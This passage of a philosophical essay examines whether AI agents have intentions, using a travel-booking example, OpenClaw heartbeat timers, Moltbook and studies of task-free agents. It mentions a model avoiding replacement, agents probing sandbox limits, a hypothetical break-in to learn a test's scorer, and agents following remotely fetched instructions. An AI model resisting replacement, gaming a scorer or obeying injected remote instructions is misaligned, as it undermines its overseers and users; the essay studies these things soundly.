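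Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) give a better reason for caution in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were too ready to see human abilities in the apes. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky seemed to make sentences in sign language until his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the films and found that Nim was mostly responding to signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and his colleagues also complain, as *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* notes, that studies of scheming often leave their main concepts vague and trust researchers to recognize examples when they see them. It would help if researchers decided beforehand what would count as evidence against a model having the goal. In the email scenario, for example, a model that wants to avoid replacement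 should behave differently when the replacement is cancelled and everything else stays the same.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a woman tells a travel company's assistant, "Get me to Porto by six on Saturday for my mother's birthday dinner, for under £300." The assistant is an agent that can search for flights, keep notes and pay. It calls itself Marta and replies that it would love to get her there in time.

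The woman's purpose is to be at the dinner. The company wants to sell tickets and has told the assistant to prefer a partner airline. The developer that trained the model wants customers to find it useful. The character, Marta, wants to please. None of these is a purpose of the system itself. The best candidate for one is in its notes, where it has written "arrive before 18:00 Saturday; cheapest first".

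Changing one thing at a time can show which of these purposes steer the booking. If the company renames the assistant Bruno and makes him gruff, the flights will probably stay the same, which would mean that Marta's eagerness had little effect. If the company deletes its instruction, the assistant may choose a different airline. If the woman says that the dinner is on Sunday, the whole search should change. If someone secretly changes the note to "20:00" after the assistant has stopped consulting her message, the assistant may book a flight that misses the dinner. In that case the note was directing the search, even though the assistant wrote it because of her request.

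Suppose the flight sells out while the assistant is paying. An assistant that reports a failure has followed a procedure. If it looks for another flight, finds none, and then puts together a flight to Lisbon and a train to Porto that arrives at half past five, it has kept to the goal and changed the means, since the woman never mentioned a train. If it does this reliably, across different wordings and obstacles, something in it commits it to getting her there and steers what it does, so it has an intention. Barandiaran and Almendros could still say, with some justification, that her arrival matters to her and not to the assistant.

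There may also be a purpose that nobody in the story had. For example, the assistant might always buy refundable tickets, though neither the woman nor the company asked for them, because that habit was rewarded in training. The habit appears whatever the prompt says, so "prompt-dependent" describes it poorly.

### Blame and moral status

If the assistant books the wrong Saturday, the woman will want her money back, and no view in this dispute implies that Marta should pay. Keshet leaves responsibility with the designers, the companies that deploy the system, its users and surrounding institutions. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* would call the mistake a malfunction, so the complaint would go to whoever made or runs the machine. Attributing an intention to the assistant doesn't by itself make it responsible. A responsible agent must also understand what it owes to others and be able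 to answer for what it did. A dog may intend to take a butcher's sausages, but its owner pays for them because the dog doesn't meet those conditions.

Whether the assistant has an intention affects how the company should fix the mistake. If the assistant merely misread the date, the company only needs to correct the calendar. If it pursues cheap fares so persistently that it gets round a warning about dates, the company has to find out why it persists, or the assistant will get round the next warning too. Shanahan and his colleagues argue that a system role-playing a character determined to survive can do as much damage as a person determined to survive. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that models are agents, but they also warn that people who treat them as stupid machines may disregard what they can do.

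Moral status, meaning whether something's interests count for their own sake, depends on more than intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some language-model agents may already have lives that can go well or badly. On one theory of wellbeing, getting what you want makes your life go better, so an agent with real desires could be better or worse off even without feelings. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter can accept that the assistant intended to reach Porto by six and still deny that a missed train would be bad for it. Barandiaran and Almendros would ask whether the assistant has to keep itself going. The assistant's notes record what it was trying to do, not whether failing would be bad for it, so they can't show which of these theories is right.

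## Software agents that act without waiting for a user

The travel assistant began work when the woman asked it to. Other agents begin without a prompt, and their owners later find that they have sent a message or rewritten a file. This looks more like acting on one's own than answering a question does, but something still has to start the model.

### How an agent keeps going

A language model stops after each reply. A program around it can keep it going by making the reply part of the next input. If the reply contains a request to open a file, the program opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. In most agents this continues until the model outputs that the task is finished, but a program can also repeat the process with no set end.

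An event can restart an agent that has finished. In *GenericAgent* (2026), the program sent the model an automatic message when the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task, so it chose its own from built-in routines for checking the computer and improving itself. Its developers had decided beforehand that it could inspect, report, make tools and do reversible maintenance, but could not publish or pay for anything.

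Many agents restart on a timer. One is OpenClaw, a free program built by Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Its documentation calls the timer a heartbeat. By default it goes off every 30 minutes, or every hour with some accounts. The program then sends the model a fixed text in the form of a message from the user, with instructions to read a checklist if there is one, follow it strictly and not repeat tasks from earlier conversations. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply with a set phrase, which the program discards.

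The chat history hides both the wake-up text and the set phrase, so the owner may see only a message at breakfast reminding her to prepare for a meeting. The message looks unprompted to her, although the model had a prompt. The program doesn't call the model if the checklist is blank, but if the file is missing, it calls the model anyway and leaves it to decide what to do. If the owner asks the agent to keep the checklist up to date, the agent writes part of its own future prompt.

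### Tracing one post on Moltbook

In January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, with people welcome to watch. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, explained how an agent joined. Its owner sent it a link to a page of instructions for signing up and adding an item to its checklist. Whenever four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch another page from Moltbook and follow that too. Willison worried that if someone took over the site, thousands of agents would follow the intruder's instructions. ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw add-ons, has a copy of the instructions but flags the add-on as suspicious. According to that copy, the recurring check, called the heartbeat, will remind the agent to read new posts, engage with other agents and post when it has something to share.

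Suppose that at four in the morning, while its owner is asleep, an agent writes on Moltbook that losing its memory files would be like moving house in the dark. Several things led to this post:

1. The timer went off, and the program called the model.
2. The checklist sent the model to Moltbook, because the owner had once told the agent to join.
3. On Moltbook the model read another agent's post about lost memories.
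4. A file describing the agent's personality told it to be wistful. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an agent reads this file at the start of every session.
5. The weights turned all this text into a sentence about moving house.

Each of these passes the but-for test, but they explain different things. Without the timer, the agent would not have written at four, though it might have written much the same thing later. Without the checklist item, it might have looked at its owner's calendar instead. If the other agent had written about cryptocurrency, the reply would probably have been about money. With a different model, the agent might have made a different comparison, or found nothing worth posting.

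The timer fits Descartes's description of an occasion best, since it determined when the agent wrote but almost nothing about what it wrote. An alarm clock does the same for a poet who gets up at five to work. The other agent's post is more like the wife's question about the door, because it gave the agent something to reply to. Which of the two counts as the occasion depends on whether one wants to know why the agent posted at four or why it wrote about memory. The checklist, the personality file and the weights were there all along, which makes them structuring causes in Dretske's sense.

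The timer and the checklist together did not guarantee a post. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook, points out that an agent prompted to check the site can choose not to post.

### Timers and people behind the posts

The example assumes that no person interfered, though people often did on Moltbook. The agents attracted worldwide attention when they discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. But a security breach revealed that the accounts of about 17,000 people controlled the site's supposed 1.5 million agents, and that a person could post as any of them.

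In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous posts from those prompted by people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their mean. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, while one that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.30, although both have a mean gap of 4 hours. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as signs of human influence.

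Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell into the first group and 54.8 per cent into the second. None of the six most widespread phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li also examined what happened after a 44-hour shutdown that followed the breach and forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. One would expect this if the irregular agents had owners who were paying close attention.

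But an attentive owner need not have dictated every post. *Autoreflection* objects that irregular timing doesn't prove human authorship, because an agent may also wake when someone mentions it, or miss a heartbeat when its owner shuts the laptop. An agent that woke every four hours but posted only when it found something interesting would also post irregularly, and Li's test might count it as under human influence. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, since an owner can tell an agent to advertise something at every heartbeat. Li's figures therefore give good reason to distrust the famous posts, but they don't show how many agents chose their own topics.

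Agents that run for longer don't necessarily start more things themselves. *OpenLife* (2026) followed a group of OpenClaw agents that at first did almost nothing except react. As more agents joined, they reacted more to one another but still started little themselves. A prompt can make an agent passive as well as active, and OpenClaw's standard instructions included the words "You have no independent goals" and encouraged agents to stay silent when idle. The researchers removed the instructions against autonomy, but they also blamed the agents' passivity on poor support for long projects and a lack of ways to earn money.

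### Eighteen runs with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran language models in a loop with no user and no stopping point. Each model received the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Whenever the model finished a response, the program immediately called it again and gave it that response as a private note to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to an operator, who answered but did not usually start conversations. It could do nothing else outside the loop.

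Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In some, the model set itself a project. In one run, o3 designed an algorithm based on ants that leave a scent to warn others away from a path, wrote a program to test it and then checked the program for errors. In other runs, the model experimented on itself. In one of these, Gemini predicted it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but began by rereading its notes. In the rest, the model philosophised about its own nature.

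| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measure of causal specificity from the jukebox example roughly shows how much the choice of model mattered. The pattern of a run has an entropy of 1.54 bits, and knowing the model reduces it by 0.97 bits. With so few runs, some of that reduction could be due to chance. Randomly assigning the same 18 results to the six models would still make the model seem to account for 0.55 bits on average. So the models probably do differ, but by less than it appears from the table.

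The models also had some contact with an operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, and o3 sent 0.7. After the operator mentioned being mortal, Claude Opus changed direction in one run and wrote about how scarcity creates significance. Szeider also used low temperatures, 0.2 or less, which tend to make repeated runs alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the similarity between runs, since Grok ran at temperature 0 and still produced all three patterns.

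### Leap years and unread budgets

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that had to set its own tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and had a file for long-term notes and tools for reading and writing files. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that tested for square numbers. These are common exercises in the text that such models learn from.

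The agent often set itself the same task again because it hadn't recorded finishing it. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent changed its next task, but it soon lost the advice because it hadn't written it down. Nachkov and his colleagues thought the model had probably never been trained to set tasks, and that better training could help.

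A larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), used a shorter instruction and placed ten models in simulated public offices with real work waiting, such as a city budget with proposals to review. The files changed only when the agent changed them. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task" or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. The agents read the office's records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. The program gave it no way to ask for one, so some of the apparent idleness may have been an attempt to wait for a user.

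When explicitly asked to summarise the files, the models produced something in 86 per cent of runs, but they read the records first in only half of them. Without a task, the models again differed greatly. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90 per cent of runs. More than half of Apertus's runs contained only empty phrases or generic text, so its activity is poor evidence that it was trying to improve the city budget.

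This study differed from Szeider's experiment in several ways. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both, and the agents in the offices could declare themselves finished. Szeider's prompt also told each model that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so it is not surprising that those models kept busy. In both studies, models responded differently to the same freedom, but the newer one is evidence against the idea that an agent without orders will usually find itself a project.

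### Doing as one likes

"Do what you want" is still a prompt. The model processes it like any other text, and different wording can change its behaviour. Kozachek and Srivastava tried four rewordings on two models. Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 30 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the wording and the office. In the education office, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the original wording. The two rewordings of "Do what you want" were "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do". One reduced that share to zero, and the other raised it to 100 per cent.

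But a person who hears "Do as you like" has also been prompted by someone else. If a host says it to three guests, and one reads, one swims and one washes the dishes, the invitation is a cause of all three activities but doesn't explain why they differ. The prompt in Szeider's experiment was a similar invitation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus both received it, so it can't explain why one built things and the other philosophised. The difference must come mainly from the models, though their settings and the operator's replies may have contributed.

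GPT-5's tendency toward projects and Claude Opus's toward philosophy need not reflect preferences. Szeider thought these patterns most plausibly came from training on human writing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives a simple example of how training can leave such a habit. A model rewarded in training only for completing household tasks was told to explore a simulated bedroom, with no goal and up to 50 steps. It looked once at the bed, the table and the drawers, then declared that it was done.

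A trained behaviour can still be a preference. A man who loves rice because he grew up eating it still loves it. A preference differs from a habit in how it affects choices when something else is on offer. He will walk further to a restaurant that serves rice, whereas someone who eats rice only out of habit will take noodles if they are nearer. Szeider's models never had to give anything up to philosophise, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a preference from a habit. One could offer Claude Opus a choice between an easy project and philosophy that takes extra steps, then reword the offer and see whether it still chose philosophy.

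For now, habit explains most of these results better. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one condition with the same ten models, except one that they had to replace with its successor. Nine of the ten kept their most frequent type of result, which is good evidence of a stable disposition. However, the most common result was writing nothing until the run ended, and Kozachek and Srivastava do not claim that their results show preferences.

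### Going beyond the request

Agents sometimes also test limits without being asked to. Kozachek and Srivastava counted how often their agents probed the boundaries of the program that contained them, for example by trying to list files outside their own folder. The agents did so in 0.7 per cent of turns, mostly by reasoning about software that the program had blocked, and made few attempts to escape. The same models probed in 0.87 turns per run instead of 0.34 when they had the same open prompts but no office records to read. One model probed about three times per run with the original wording, but hardly ever after a rewording that kept the meaning, so its probing probably did not come from a settled aim of getting out.

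An agent may also go beyond a request in order to do well at it. Suppose that agents taking a test of hacking skills break into a real company to find out how the test's scorer works. The test did not ask for a real break-in, so the request alone does not explain the attack. The agents were trying to get a high score, but that purpose still came with the test. If they carried on with the attack after learning that the score no longer counted, that would be better evidence of an independent purpose.

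Suppose that, in a simulation, a new model often attacks computers outside its assignment and an older model rarely does. If both faced the same conditions, the difference must come from the models themselves. The new model might have a stronger drive to finish the assignment, less regard for the assignment's limits, or more skill at an attack that both models attempted. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the new model an easy, permitted way to finish. If it then left the other computers alone, it had probably attacked them in order to finish the assignment. If it still attacked them, the assignment would be a less likely explanation, though the cause could still be a habit from training.

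### Inputs that never stop

Carchidi argues in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* that agents differ from chatbots only in how much they can produce. Their actions depend on inputs, even when hours pass between the two. He considers the suggestion that someone might release agents into an open environment, with Moltbook as the obvious candidate. He replies that people had to register their agents and direct them to post, and that the heartbeat then kept them going.

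He is right that every post on Moltbook had earlier inputs among its causes, but people never act without inputs either. A woman lying awake in a dark, quiet room still feels the sheets and hears her own breathing. If she decides to get up and write a letter, no one can show that she would have done so without any sensory input, because no one can remove all of it. So if having an earlier input were enough to show that a system merely responds, it would show the same about her.

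Carchidi could answer that we can identify the input that controls an agent's output but can't do the same for the woman. An agent's inputs are easier to list than hers, since a program can record them all, but the list doesn't show which input controlled the post about moving house. To find out, someone would have to change the inputs one at a time, and the output would still depend on the weights as well. Some of an agent's inputs also depend on what it does. In Kozachek and Srivastava's offices, an agent read only files it had chosen to open after the first turn, much as Dewey's child saw the candle because he kept looking at it.

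Between inputs, a resting brain stays active and a fly in a plain white drum keeps trying to turn, whereas an OpenClaw model computes nothing until its program next calls it. Szeider removed most of this gap by calling each model again as soon as it had finished. One could also count the timer as part of the agent, and then the agent wakes itself.

A built-in timer would not give an agent any more control. A patch of tissue in the human heart starts each beat without a signal from the brain, but people do not decide when their hearts beat. An agent's actions once it is running are better evidence of control. Claude Sonnet 4 was told to do what it wanted in a simulated office that monitored waterways. It read each file once, wrote that it now understood them, and stopped at the ninth turn. Mistral-Small-2603 repeated its actions for all fifty turns and ended by opening the file it had read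 first.
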